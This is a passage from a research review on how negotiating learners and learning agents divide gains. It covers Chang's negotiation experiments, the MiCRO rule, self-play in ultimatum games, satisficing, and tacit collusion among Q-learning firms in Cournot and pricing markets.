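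A learner that can only accept or reject offers depends on its opponent for efficient deals. Chang showed this at a discount factor of 0.94 with two linear opponents that had the same timetable but built their offers differently. One chose at random among the splits that met its target, and its deals with the learner were on average 0.54 from the Pareto frontier and 1.64 from the Nash point. The other started by giving up the issues it valued least, which keeps offers on the frontier. Its deals were 0.46 from the Nash point, and the learner's average payoff was 2.61, compared with 1.84 against the first opponent.

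Those deals look fair mainly because of when the learner stopped. It settled after 5.7 rounds on average, when the opponent's scheduled concessions had reached roughly the middle of the frontier. The best time to settle would have been round 9 or 10. (The single-pie formula gives round 16, but an opponent that first concedes the issues it values least offers the learner more value early on.) By round 9, the deal on the table would have been (4.7, 3.3), more than twice as far from the Nash point as the learner's actual deals. After discounting, it would have been worth only about 3% more to the learner, so the learner had little incentive to find it.

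### Learning what to offer

Next, Chang let the learner make the offers and the opponent decide whether to accept them. After training on 3,000 games against a mixture of opponents, the learner played 400 games against a linear opponent, without discounting. Chang compared three distributions for drawing offers: the normal distribution; the Cauchy distribution, which has a sharper peak but produces extreme values more often; and the beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1.

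| Source of offers | Learner's average payoff | Distance to the frontier | Distance to the Nash point | Average rounds | Range of payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4.99 | 0.08 | 1.59 | 11.0 | 0.29 |
| Cauchy | 5.05 | 0.22 | 2.26 | 14.7 | 4.40 |
| Beta | 3.59 | 1.00 | 1.74 | 10.1 | 5.38 |
| Random, untrained | – | 1.25 | 1.90 | – | – |

Chang preferred the Cauchy distribution for its higher average, which is 5.3 in the study's text but 5.05 in its table. In the table, that average is only slightly higher than the normal distribution's, and the results are far less consistent. The Cauchy distribution also ended further from the Nash point than random offers did.

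The better learners ended near the frontier because they pursued their own payoff. In any given round, the opponent accepts every offer that meets its target, whatever its makeup. The learner therefore does best by meeting that target while giving up as few of its own points as possible. It does this by conceding issue 1, which is worth 1 point to the learner and 3 to the opponent. Maximizing one party's payoff while holding the other's fixed leads to the frontier by definition. Chang's learner discovered this trade without being told the opponent's values. Its claim on issue 1 varied most during the talks, while it held on to the other two issues.

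The learner has no similar incentive to reach a fair deal. How much it must give up depends on the opponent's target, which depends only on the round. In the three-issue game, a linear opponent's target is 6 − 0.3t points in round t. By round 10 it will accept 3 points, so the learner can take issues 2 and 3 for a deal of (5, 3). In round 19 it will accept 0.3 points, which leaves the learner 5.9. That deal is on the Pareto frontier, but its Nash product is only 1.77, compared with a maximum of 16.

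The normal-distribution learner's offers clustered around (5, 3), probably because of the frontier's shape. Between rounds 4 and 10, each extra round of waiting raises the learner's best available payoff by 0.3 points. After round 10, each round adds only 0.1 points, while the deadline and its penalty get closer. The Cauchy learner waited longer, nearly 15 rounds on average, when a perfectly efficient offer would have earned it about 5.5. It lost most of that advantage because its offers were scattered. Both learners' deals would have been less fair if they had played better.

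### Opponents that return concessions

Waiting doesn't work against an opponent that concedes only when the learner does. Chang tried two versions of the best-known rule of this kind, tit-for-tat. In both experiments the opponent made an offer and the learner either accepted it or made a counter-offer, so only the learner could close the deal.

Relative tit-for-tat treats each issue separately. It multiplies its last claim on an issue by a ratio:

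next claim = last claim × (share the learner offered it before ÷ share the learner offers it now)

It then keeps the result within fixed limits. If the learner raises the opponent's share of an issue from 0.4 to 0.5, the ratio is 0.8, and the opponent cuts its own claim on that issue by a fifth. The full formula also allows a lag, so the opponent can respond to older concessions.

This rule can be exploited because it matches shares of an issue regardless of what they are worth. The learner gives ground on issue 1, which it values least, and the opponent responds by giving ground on issue 1 too, although it values that issue most. The learner loses 1 point per unit conceded, while the opponent loses 3. Chang found that the learner converged on keeping issues 2 and 3, that its payoff exceeded 3, and that the opponent's offers moved away from the Pareto frontier. Since final deals came from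 the opponent's offers, this exploitation probably also wasted value.

Bayesian tit-for-tat measures concessions in points. It works in three steps:

1. It calculates how much the learner's latest concession is worth to it, and adjusts its own target to match.
2. It estimates the learner's values from the learner's past claims. It divides each set of claims by its total, averages the results and multiplies by 6.
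3. Among the offers that meet its own target, it picks the one that the estimate rates as best for the learner.

Suppose the learner first demands all three issues and then gives up issue 1. The opponent then estimates the learner's values as 1, 2.5 and 2.5, while the true values are 1, 2 and 3. This estimate is crude but good enough, because the opponent only needs to rank the trades correctly. By these estimates, the learner gains 2.5 points for every point the opponent gives up on issue 3, 1.25 on issue 2 and 0.33 on issue 1. The opponent therefore concedes issue 3 first, then issue 2, then issue 1, which is the order that keeps its offers on the frontier.

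Against this opponent, the learner began with near-random play. By training epoch 1,450, it reached deals near the Nash point in only four moves. Holding out no longer helped, because the opponent did not move unless the learner did, and discounting made a deal worth less with every extra round. The opponent also used its estimates to turn the learner's concessions into efficient trades. The learner therefore became cooperative while still maximizing only its own payoff.

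It is unclear how far this result extends. Chang used only one pair of value weights, and the rival fairness rules also allow (4, 4) for that pair. The opponent matches concessions without calculating a Nash product, so in a lopsided game its rule might not lead to the Nash solution. Chang also illustrates the tit-for-tat results with snapshots from training and does not report averages over repeated runs.

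### MiCRO, a rule without learning

A tit-for-tat agent has to judge how large a concession is, which is difficult when the other party's values are private. *An Analysis of the Linear Bilateral ANAC Domains* (De Jonge, 2022) introduced MiCRO (Minimal Concession in Reply to new Offers), a rule that avoids this problem by counting offers.

Before the talks, MiCRO ranks every deal from best to worst for itself. On each turn, it proposes the next deal on its list if it has made no more distinct offers than it has received. Otherwise, it repeats one of its earlier offers at random. It accepts an offer that is at least as good as the worst deal it is currently willing to propose, and it never goes below its walk-away value. It does not model its opponent, has no parameters to tune and needs only a ranking of the deals.

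The three-issue game shows how this works if the issues can't be split, which leaves eight possible deals. Two MiCRO agents take turns proposing deals, starting with their favourites. The first proposes (6, 0), (5, 3) and (4, 2), and the second proposes (0, 6), (3, 5) and (2, 4). The first agent's next-best deals are (3, 5) and (3, 1), which are tied. If it proposes (3, 5), the second agent accepts, because its own next proposal would give it only 3. The Nash product is 15, the highest possible without splitting an issue, even though neither agent knew what the other wanted.

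De Jonge tested MiCRO against leading entrants from the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), an annual contest, begun in 2010, between negotiating programs. Many of those programs try to infer the opponent's preferences or predict its concessions. The table gives average payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1, with and without the games each agent played against itself, which favour MiCRO.

| Rivals | MiCRO, all games | Best rival, all games | MiCRO, without games against itself | Best rival, without games against itself |
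|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top agents of 2012 | 0.689 | 0.66 | 0.663 | 0.66 |
| Top agents of 2013 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Top agents of 2018 | 0.667 | 0.654 | 0.641 | 0.636 |
| Top agents of 2019 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

MiCRO came first or tied for first every time, though its margins were small. The 2018 and 2019 agents also played under somewhat different rules from those they were designed for. In all four groups, a pair of MiCRO agents formed a Nash equilibrium among the programs tested.

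The test problems are part of the explanation. Two MiCRO agents move down their lists at the same pace until some deal is acceptable to both. De Jonge calls the lowest payoffs they will accept at that moment the balance values. In 29 of the 35 problems from ANAC 2012 and 2013, the balance values were within 0.1 of both parties' payoffs at the Nash bargaining solution, and in 20 they were within 0.05.

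De Jonge traced this to a kind of symmetry. If the Nash deal ranks equally high on both parties' lists, agents that work down their lists at the same pace reach exactly its payoffs. If it ranked third on one list and thirtieth on the other, the agents would agree before the second party had worked through the 29 deals it preferred, or just as it finished. That party would get at least its Nash payoff and probably more. An agent may therefore land near the Nash solution in the standard problems because of how those problems were written.

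De Jonge concludes that these problems are too easy to show the value of modelling the opponent, not that such modelling is useless, and recommends testing new agents on harder problems or at least comparing them with MiCRO. MiCRO has remained competitive since. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa, 2025) reports that it finished only ninth of 19 in ANAC 2022, but that a later analysis found it formed the best equilibrium among the entrants. In 2023 it came second of 15. The paper also extends MiCRO to three-party talks, where it averaged 0.814 against past winners. The runner-up, AgreeableAgent2018, averaged 0.805, a gap that may be due to chance.

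The competition has moved towards harder settings. Its 2025 edition focused on negotiations over several deals and on agents that run many negotiations at once in a supply chain, as described by Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues (2026), in *[COMP25] The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results*.

### Learners against tougher scripts

An agent that learns to adapt to opponents that concede on a schedule can become easy to exploit. As de Jonge points out, the best reply to opponents that all concede over time is to work out how far they will concede and wait until they do. But if every agent adapts this way, the best reply is to refuse to concede, because the others will give in.

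In *Towards General Negotiation Strategies with End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, Renting, Moerland and colleagues (2024) trained an agent that outperformed some simple baseline opponents on randomly generated problems. When they repeated the experiment with ANAC 2022 entrants added, the agent did much worse against every opponent, including those it had previously beaten. They suspect that their network's design left the agent little ability to recognize what kind of opponent it was facing.

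Of the entrants, ChargingBoul gained the most from their agent. This hand-written program averaged about 0.96 out of a possible 1 against it. *ChargingBoul* (Shymanski, 2025) describes the program's strategy as a Boulware timetable with some adjustments. By default, the program's target follows the time-based formula with a floor of 0.5 and c = 0.1, so it has conceded almost nothing halfway through the talks. After each negotiation, it classifies the opponent as Boulware, Hardliner or Conceder and adjusts its timetable for their next meeting. It finished second on individual payoff in ANAC 2022, 0.001 behind the winner.

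A learned strategy can also fail when the opponents stay the same but gain other options. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to negotiate freight prices one-to-one against an opponent drawn each episode from five hand-designed programs. They then placed it in a simulated market with eight rival types of carrier. Every carrier bargained with every shipper, and a matching procedure paired them, with shippers preferring the lowest price they had agreed.

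With equal numbers on both sides, the learned carrier tied for the highest profit margin, at about $90 per negotiation, and found a shipper 62% of the time. When carriers were scarce, it averaged $142, more than any of its eight rivals. When shippers were scarce, it found one only 16% of the time and its average fell to $41, although four rivals averaged less. An opponent that refused the learner's price in training got nothing, but a shipper in the market could turn to a cheaper carrier, which changed the shipper's disagreement point and weakened the learner's bargaining position.

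## What do agents learn by self-play?

Self-play differs from training against a scripted opponent because each agent's best reply changes as the other learns. A proposer whose offers are often refused learns to offer more, while a responder that sees only low offers learns to accept them. The final split can depend on which agent adjusts first.

Avrahami, Güth and colleagues (2010) argue in *Learning (Not) To Yield* that when people play the ultimatum game repeatedly, the split stays unequal if responders give in first, because proposers never need to learn to offer more. If proposers learn quickly that low offers fail, play moves toward an equal split.

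A simple learning rule in *Learning in Extensive-Form Games* (Roth and Erev, 1995) shows why proposers might yield first. Each player chooses strategies with probabilities proportional to their scores, then adds the round's payoff to the score of the strategy it used. Suppose the players divide 10 units. If the proposer demands 9 and the responder accepts, the proposer's strategy gains 9 points but the responder's gains only 1, so the responder learns only slowly that a small offer is better than nothing. A proposer whose large demands are rejected, however, can gain 5 or 6 points at a time from moderate ones. *Relative versus Absolute Speed of Adjustment in Strategic Environments* (Cooper, Feltovich and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting prediction that proposers stop making small offers faster than responders stop rejecting them.

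In Roth and Erev's simulations, such learners stayed far from the subgame-perfect split for a very long time, and their starting scores affected where they ended up. The same learning rule quickly reached the subgame-perfect outcome in a market game where several buyers competed for one object.

### Chang's two-offer game

Chang trained the same kind of networks in self-play, first on a single pie. The players took turns making offers for up to 20 rounds, and a proposer could only offer an even split or keep 90% for itself. Each round, the pie shrank by 10% in one version of the game and grew by 30% in the other.

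In the growing game, the agents learned to wait almost until the deadline, when the pie was about 146 times its original size. Chang interprets this as cooperation, by analogy with the centipede game. In that game, two players take turns choosing whether to let a pot grow or end the game by taking the larger share. Backward induction, which works out the best move in the last round and then in each earlier one, predicts that the first player will end the game at once.

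However, a player in Chang's game cannot take anything without the other's agreement. The player who makes the last offer can expect to keep 90% of the final pie, about 131 units, so it has no reason to settle earlier, and the other player cannot force it to. Backward induction therefore also predicts a long wait, so the wait is not evidence of cooperation.

The split is more informative, because backward induction predicts a 90-10 division in the last round. In that round, 53% of player 1's offers were even and 47% were 90-10. A proposer maximizing its own payoff would mix the two only if they had the same expected payoff. For that to hold, a responder that accepted every even offer would have to refuse about 44% of the 90-10 offers. Chang suggests that offers became more even in later rounds because this made acceptance more likely. But 53% is also close to the 50% expected from a network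 with no preference between the two offers. Player 1's average reward dipped repeatedly during training, which Chang attributes in one passage to spells of even offers and in another to failed talks.

In the shrinking game, the talks eventually lasted about one round, while player 2's reward rose and player 1's fell. Chang infers that player 2 learned to reject the opening offer, and argues that perfectly rational players would end the game immediately. But backward induction can predict the same delay. If player 2 has the last turn, as in a 20-round game that player 1 opens, it can keep 90% of the final pie. That is worth 81% of the pie one round earlier, so player 2 would refuse even an equal split in that earlier round.

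The same reasoning applies back to the first round. Player 2 rejects the first offer and demands 90% in the second round. Player 1 accepts the remaining 10%, because waiting two more rounds for another 10% would be worth only 8.1% now. This outcome is unfair, and it wastes a tenth of the original pie because player 1 cannot make an opening offer between 50% and 90%.

### A threat in the three-issue game?

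Chang then used self-play in the three-issue game, with a discount factor of 0.95. Chang plots one side's reward as the offer network's and the other's as the acceptance network's. At first, the accepting side accepted any offer that gave it something, and the proposer earned more. Around training epoch 1,600, both rewards dropped to −1, the penalty for failing to agree. After that, the proposer conceded more.

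Chang interprets this as a non-credible threat by the responder, which pushed the proposer to make fairer offers by sometimes forcing a no-deal outcome. Refusing an early offer can be sensible if a better one is likely to follow. But a responder that refuses at the last opportunity loses the offer and incurs the penalty, so refusing half a point leaves it 1.5 points worse off than accepting.

Such a threat can survive learning because agents get little practice at situations that rarely occur. Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995), in *Learning To Be Imperfect*, studied this in simulated populations playing the ultimatum game with a pie of 40 units. Each proposer has a fixed offer and each responder a minimum it will accept. Strategies that earn more than average spread, so the share xi of proposers using offer i changes at the rate

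xi × (payoff of offer i − average payoff of proposers)

Gale and colleagues also added noise, in the form of a small fraction of players who pick strategies at random. The subgame-perfect offer is 1 unit. Starting with every strategy equally common, they obtained these results:

| Noise among responders | Most common final offer, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Ten times that of proposers | 9 |
| Equal to that of proposers | 7 |
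| A tenth of that of proposers | 2 or 3 |

A responder who would refuse 4 units loses money only when someone offers 4 or less. Once such offers become rare, refusers face almost no pressure to change, and noise can keep enough of them in the population to deter proposers from making low offers. Gale and colleagues argue that responders will tend to be noisier because low offers leave them less at stake. When they made noise depend on the stakes, the final offer was 9 in all 16 settings they tested from the same starting point.

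This mechanism can keep players refusing very low offers, but it does not necessarily produce an even split. An offer of 9 out of 40 is only 22.5%. The outcome hardly changed when the share of noisy players who offered and demanded half rose to as much as 95%. Refusals also lead to larger losses in Chang's game because of the penalty.

It also does not explain why Chang's accepting side started to force negotiations to fail. Under the policy-gradient formula, a reward of −1 makes the preceding actions less likely, so a refusal that ends in no deal makes the agent less likely to refuse again. The proposer might make better offers in later negotiations, but the reward for each negotiation does not include those gains.

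More likely, the accepting side waited too long, as Chang's acceptance network did against a scripted opponent. Exploration noise could have had a similar effect, because both networks choose their actions partly at random.

The proposer's concessions don't prove that it faced a threat either. If talks fail after the proposer demands nearly everything, the penalty makes those demands less likely, and it can only move toward smaller ones. This could happen even if the accepting side's refusals didn't depend on how much it was offered.

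One way to check is to stop training and show the acceptance network a range of offers in the last round. An agent that has learned a threat should refuse low offers and accept higher ones, whereas an agent that refuses by accident should not show this pattern. Chang does not report this test. The evidence is a single training curve, and Chang does not say how often other runs followed the same course.

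Chang also compares the result with work by Martin Nowak and colleagues on evolution in the ultimatum game. In their simulations, fair players took over when proposers could find out which offers a responder had accepted before, so refusing a low offer brought better offers later. Chang's learners had no such incentive to refuse, because their reward stopped at the end of each negotiation.

### Learners that value future negotiations

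In *Decoding fairness*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave ultimatum-game players that incentive. The players learned through Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation. They stored these estimates in a table rather than a neural network, so this is not deep reinforcement learning.

Two players repeatedly divide a pie of size 1 and swap roles after each round. The proposer offers 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8, and the responder simultaneously chooses one of the same numbers as the least it will accept. Each player has one table for proposing and another for responding. The situation s is the offer and minimum from the previous round, which gives nine possibilities. Players usually choose the action with the highest estimate, but explore at random 1% of the time. After each round, they update the estimate for the action a they took:

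Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α (payoff + γ × best estimate in the next situation)

The learning rate α controls how quickly new results replace old ones. The discount factor γ is the weight the agent places on future rounds. Unlike the discount factor in Rubinstein's game, it does not shrink the pie.

Fair offers became common when α was small and γ was large. Zheng and colleagues compared four combinations of α and γ in detail, this time with 10% exploration.

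| Learning rate α | Discount factor γ | Behaviour after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | Mostly even offers with responders demanding half; some low offers that responders accept |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | Low offers that responders accept |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | Unstable switching between low and even offers |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | Responders accept anything; proposers choose almost at random |

A simplified calculation shows why future rewards matter. Suppose a responder always keeps that role and can accept 0.3 forever, which is worth 0.3/(1 − γ). If one refusal would persuade the proposer to offer 0.5 from then on, refusing is worth 0.5γ/(1 − γ), so it is the better choice when γ exceeds 0.6. In the simulations, fair and low offers were about equally common at γ = 0.6 and α = 0.12. If the low offer is 0.45, the threshold is 0.9, and at γ = 0.9 the two outcomes were again about equally common.

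The proposer, however, may not give in. With the usual low offer of 0.3, Zheng and colleagues' analysis implies that a single refusal changes an established proposer's preference only if

α > 0.2 / (0.7 − 0.5γ)

At γ = 0.9, this requires a learning rate above 0.8. By the same arithmetic, a proposer with a learning rate of 0.1 would need 16 refusals without a success in between. A small learning rate therefore makes established habits, fair or unfair, slower to change.

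Early in training, the players abandon combinations that fail to produce deals, and by about round 60,000 nearly every round ends in agreement. Responders then sometimes try demanding half. In some runs the proposer raises its offer and both players settle there. In others the proposer does not, and the responder goes back to accepting 0.3. Random exploration rarely changes these preferences once they have formed, which is why early events matter so much. An average of 80% fair offers can therefore reflect mostly fair runs and a few unfair ones, rather than a compromise within each run.

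Limiting agents to a few possible offers also favors an even split. With a low offer of 0.1, nearly all play became fair, but raising it to 0.25 reduced the proportion of fair play to about 80%. Agents that could offer any amount might settle somewhat below half, because holding out for the last few percent brings little extra reward.

Swapping roles makes the fairness result harder to interpret. If both players offer 0.3 and accept it, each receives 0.7 in one round and 0.3 in the next, so their long-run averages are equal, just as they would be with even offers. Zheng and colleagues found the same fairness result with fixed roles, where low offers leave one player permanently worse off. They also found it when they arranged 50 players in a line and had each play against its neighbours. The players chose the fair strategy more than 80% of the time.

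*A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) reports that a later study on a two-dimensional grid also found more fairness when learners valued past experience and future rewards. *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework* (2026) instead adds fairness to the learners' objectives.

### Satisficing and falling aspirations

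Agents can also reach good deals by satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for no longer looking for improvements once a payoff is good enough. *Nash Equilibrium or Nash Bargaining* (Stimpson and Goodrich) and *Learning ε-Pareto Efficient Solutions With Minimal Knowledge Requirements Using Satisficing* (Crandall and Goodrich, 2004) studied a satisficing rule in repeated matrix games, where players choose actions simultaneously and a table gives their payoffs.

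Each agent starts with a high aspiration, the payoff it currently considers good enough. It then repeats three steps:

1. If its last payoff met its aspiration, it repeats its last action. Otherwise, it picks an action at random.
2. It receives a payoff and checks whether that meets its aspiration.
3. It changes its aspiration to λ × old aspiration + (1 − λ) × payoff, where λ is between 0 and 1.

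Neither agent needs to know the payoff table or see what the other did. At first, no outcome satisfies both agents, so they keep exploring and their aspirations fall. The first outcomes that can satisfy both lie near the Pareto frontier. If the agents happen to play one of these, they stop exploring and repeat their actions. If their aspirations fall too quickly, they may miss these outcomes and settle for a worse one.

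Crandall and Goodrich call an outcome ε-Pareto-efficient if no other outcome would raise every agent's payoff by more than ε. In one round, an agent's aspiration can fall by at most (1 − λ) times the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs. Dividing ε by this maximum fall gives a minimum number of rounds in which only ε-Pareto-efficient outcomes can satisfy every agent.

Suppose two agents have three actions each, payoffs range from −5 to 3, and ε is 0.5. With λ = 0.99, this period lasts at least about six rounds. If the agents choose randomly throughout it, they have at least a one-in-nine chance per round of finding a near-efficient outcome, and about a 50% chance overall. With λ = 0.999, the period lasts about 62 rounds and the chance exceeds 99.9%. Crandall and Goodrich proved that a high enough λ makes success as likely as desired in a large class of games.

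The proof requires both agents to have a chance of playing a near-efficient outcome during that period. It can fail if one agent has an action that always gives it a fairly high payoff, because that agent may become satisfied and stop exploring before the two agents find an outcome that is better for both.

To test fairness, Crandall and Goodrich used a version that occasionally raises a satisfied agent's aspiration and restarts the search. One test was a social dilemma in which agents divide resources between a selfish goal and a shared one. An agent always scores higher in a single round by being selfish, but both do better if both contribute everything to the shared goal. Two agents with four actions each settled on full cooperation 86.6% of the time, on other efficient outcomes 8.4% of the time, and on an inefficient outcome 5% of the time. In another game, where the two efficient outcomes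 had payoffs of (4, 3) and (3, 4), the agents spent half their time at each.

Stimpson and Goodrich found that when satisficing agents started with similar aspirations, full cooperation was the most likely of the efficient outcomes. Full cooperation is the Nash bargaining solution of the social dilemma they played. Q-learning agents usually settled on mutual selfishness in the same dilemma, even with a discount factor of 0.9. Unlike a payoff-maximizing learner, a satisficing agent that is satisfied with cooperation doesn't test whether selfishness would earn a higher payoff. Satisficing agents did worse in larger groups, and with ten agents their average reward approached that of random play.

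The link to the Nash solution may not hold in asymmetric games. While both agents explore at random, their aspirations fall on average along a straight line from their starting point toward the average payoffs of random play. If each starts at its highest possible payoff, this is close to the line used to find the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, with random play as the disagreement point. The rule might therefore favour that solution over Nash's when the two differ.

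### How close self-play comes to the Nash solution

Agreement is the easiest of the three standards to show. Zheng and colleagues' agents agreed in nearly every round, and every agreement was efficient because they were dividing a single pie. Their even split is the Nash solution for one round with equal, linear payoffs, but they reached it only under some learning settings and had only three offers to choose from.

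Chang's three-issue game could reveal inefficient agreements, but for the self-play run Chang reports only rewards, not how far the deals were from the Pareto frontier or the Nash point. Chang concludes from the scripted and self-play experiments together that learners forced to concede tend to keep issues 2 and 3. That gives (5, 3), which is efficient but not the Nash solution of (4, 4).

The evidence for near-efficiency is strongest for satisficing and includes a proof, but the proof applies to matrix games, and the satisficing rule does not maximize payoff. Li and colleagues trained deep reinforcement learning agents by self-play in Deal or No Deal and later tested one with human partners. They chose that agent partly for its high combined payoff, so its results may be better than those of a typical training run. Agents that reach deals with the partners they trained with also may not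 reach deals with partners from another run.

Except for Zheng and colleagues' fixed-role test, all the fairness results above come from games that treat the two sides alike or let them take turns in the stronger role. In most of these games, equal payoffs and the Nash solution coincide, so they cannot show which one the agents would reach if the parties had different values or outside options.

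## How do learners divide the gains when the parties are unequal?

When two parties have different costs or attitudes to risk, the fairness rules lead to different deals, so we can test which rule, if any, describes the deals that unequal learners reach. The most detailed evidence comes from simulated firms that bargain tacitly, through how much each chooses to produce, without ever exchanging offers.

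### Firms with different costs

*The Spoils of Algorithmic Collusion* (Martin, Normann and colleagues, 2025) simulates two firms that sell the same product and repeatedly choose how much to make, a setting called a Cournot duopoly. The market price is 91 minus the firms' total output, and each firm has its own cost per unit. If both limit output, the price rises and both can earn more, but each is then tempted to produce extra. Limiting output together without an explicit agreement is called tacit collusion.

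The firms were tabular Q-learners, like those of Zheng and colleagues. Each chose a quantity between 0 and 45, in steps of three, after seeing what both had produced in the previous round. The discount factor for future profits was 0.95. Exploration decreased during training, which ended once neither firm's preferred choices had changed for 100,000 rounds. Martin and colleagues ran the simulation 1,000 times for each of seven cost settings, from equal costs of 19 to costs of 1 and 37.

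The right disagreement point isn't obvious, because the firms keep trading whether or not they cooperate. Martin and colleagues tried two candidates. One is competition, the Nash equilibrium of a single round, in which total output is 48 in all seven settings. The other is a flooded market, where each firm earns the most it can while its rival produces 45 units. In the middle setting, with costs of 10 and 28, the firms' profits are 1,089 and 225 under competition and 324 and 81 in a flooded market.

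They then compared the learners' results with several rules. One of these, Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf's equal relative gains, multiplies both disagreement profits by the same factor, the largest the Pareto frontier allows. Martin and colleagues did not test the Nash bargaining solution, but it can be calculated from their model. The table shows each rule's outcome in the middle setting if the firms produce the same quantities every round.

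| Rule | Disagreement point | Low-cost firm | High-cost firm | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cooperation | – | 1,089 | 225 | 1,314 |
| Equal split | – | 610 | 610 | 1,220 |
| Equal relative gains | Flooded market | 1,144 | 286 | 1,430 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Competition | 1,136 | 291 | 1,427 |
| Nash | Competition | 1,168 | 272 | 1,440 |
| Nash | Flooded market | 902 | 431 | 1,333 |

In all seven settings, the learners' average profits lay on or near the Pareto frontier. Equal relative gains, measured from a flooded market, best matched their total profit, with an average squared distance of 654 (a typical error of about 26, taking the square root). The average squared distance was 823 for Kalai–Smorodinsky measured from competition, 7,945 for competition itself (a typical error of about 89) and 145,750 for an equal split (about 382).

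The equal split's poor fit is unsurprising, since in the middle setting it would give the low-cost firm far less than it could earn by competing. The results do not clearly show which of the better-fitting rules is best, because equal relative gains and Kalai–Smorodinsky give almost the same profits in the table, and the Nash solution measured from competition is close to both. In a second series of settings, where the low-cost firm's cost stayed at 19, Kalai–Smorodinsky fitted total profit better than equal relative gains, with a distance of 309 against 1,626.

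The rules are easier to tell apart when the costs are 1 and 37, where the learners' total profit was about 1,800. Equal relative gains predicts 1,821. The Nash solution predicts 1,869 if the disagreement point is competition, but only about 1,430 if it is a flooded market. On this evidence, equal relative gains describes the learners better than the Nash solution does, and the choice of disagreement point matters more than the choice between the two rules.

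That setting casts doubt on Martin and colleagues' claim that both firms earned significantly more than under competition at every degree of inequality. Competition also yields a total of 1,800 when the costs are 1 and 37, so the two firms cannot both have gained much. If the learners had followed equal relative gains exactly, the low-cost firm would have earned 1,751, slightly less than the 1,764 it could get by competing.

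In an earlier study of firms that set prices instead of quantities, the less efficient firm also received a disproportionate share of the gain from collusion. The study, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), kept one firm's cost at 1 and lowered the other's in steps to 0.25. As the costs diverged, the firms' average profit gain fell from 85% to 71% of the gain from full collusion. Calvano and colleagues attribute part of this drop to the lack of side payments, because maximizing joint profit would require the less efficient firm to sell less without being compensated.

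### How memory supports an agreement

When Martin and colleagues removed the firms' memory of the previous round, profits fell to about the competitive level in every cost setting. A firm that cannot see what its rival did cannot respond to overproduction, so the rival has no reason to limit its own output, and the only equilibrium is to compete.

Remembering one round is enough to change this. Suppose both firms have a cost of 19 and follow this rule: produce 18 if both produced 18 or both produced 27 in the last round, and otherwise produce 27. As long as they cooperate, each makes 18 units and earns 648 per round. A firm that cheats can earn at most 729, by producing 27, which is a gain of 81. In the next round, both produce 27 and earn 486 each, 162 less than if they had kept cooperating. After discounting, the cheater's loss is 154, which is more than the 81 it gained.

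The punishment is credible too. A firm that produced less than 27 during the punishment round could earn at most 504 instead of 486, but it would trigger another round of punishment. Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, state the general condition that the gain from deviating must not exceed the loss from the punishment that follows, including when a firm deviates from the punishment itself.

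It is less clear that learned policies work this way. Martin and colleagues forced one firm to make its most profitable one-round deviation, then let both firms return to their learned policies. In more than 60% of runs, neither firm could gain by deviating. Calvano and colleagues ran a similar test with prices. The rival responded to a forced price cut by cutting its own price, and prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven rounds. The deviation was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. *Tacit Algorithmic Collusion* (Schildknecht, 2026) reproduced both the high profits and the price wars.

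Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, dispute that these price wars keep prices high. They trained 1,024 pairs of agents in Calvano and colleagues' market and then stopped the learning. A one-round price cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, as expected. But the rival also lowered its price after a forced price *increase*, which is hard to explain as deterrence. They then calculated each agent's best strategy against its partner's fixed policy, with no limit on how long it could deviate. This strategy raised discounted profits by 17.5% on average, but the agents had stopped exploring before they discovered it.

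By this account, an apparent agreement can last because neither side tries breaking it, even though doing so would be profitable. Martin and colleagues tested only one-round deviations, so the apparent agreement between their firms could have lasted for the same reason.

Sivachandran and Paleja discouraged punishment by reducing an agent's reward whenever its policy responded differently to a rival's defection than to the rival's cooperation. Collusion fell substantially in both quantity-setting and price-setting games. In the price-setting game, the method also worked with deep Q-networks, which replace the table with a neural network. These results suggest that responses to past behaviour matter, but the method also steers agents toward competitive play, which could explain some of the drop in collusion.

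In *Q-learning agents in a Cournot oligopoly model*, Waltman and Kaymak (2008) found that simulated learning firms can restrict output even when punishment is impossible. Calvano and colleagues note that the firms restricted output even more when they were short-sighted and had no memory, and suspect that they had failed to learn their best strategy. Profits above the competitive level therefore do not prove that learners have reached an agreement.

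### What kind of efficiency the firms reached

Martin and colleagues assume that each firm produces a constant quantity when they derive the Pareto frontier. When the firms' costs differ, this frontier curves inward, because the low-cost firm could have made every one of the high-cost firm's units more cheaply.

Nash's theory rules out such dents by allowing coin tosses between deals. Firms that meet repeatedly could get the same effect by taking turns. With costs of 1 and 37, the low-cost firm earns 2,025 in a round when it sells alone, and the high-cost firm earns 729 when it does. If the low-cost firm sold alone in about 86% of rounds and the high-cost firm in the rest, the low-cost firm would average 1,751, the same as under equal relative gains. The high-cost firm would average about 99 instead of 70. Taking turns can therefore earn both firms more than a deal that is efficient among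 constant quantities.

An outcome can also be efficient for the firms but inefficient once buyers are counted. The learners cut total output from 48 to about 40, which raised the price from 43 to about 51. Consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they paid, fell from 1,152 to about 800. With equal costs, the two firms together gained only about 123. Buyers have no say in the bargain, so their losses are not counted in the Pareto frontier or any of the fairness rules.

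These firms are a loose model of the agents in the previous sections because they use tables instead of neural networks and cannot propose or reject a split.

### Averse to risk

Parties can also be unequal in how they feel about risk. Nash's solution predicts that the more risk-averse party gets less when they divide something of a fixed size. In the pie example from Garrido-Merchán, where the risk-averse party's utility is the square root of its share, giving the risk-neutral party a share x yields a Nash product of

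x√(1 − x)

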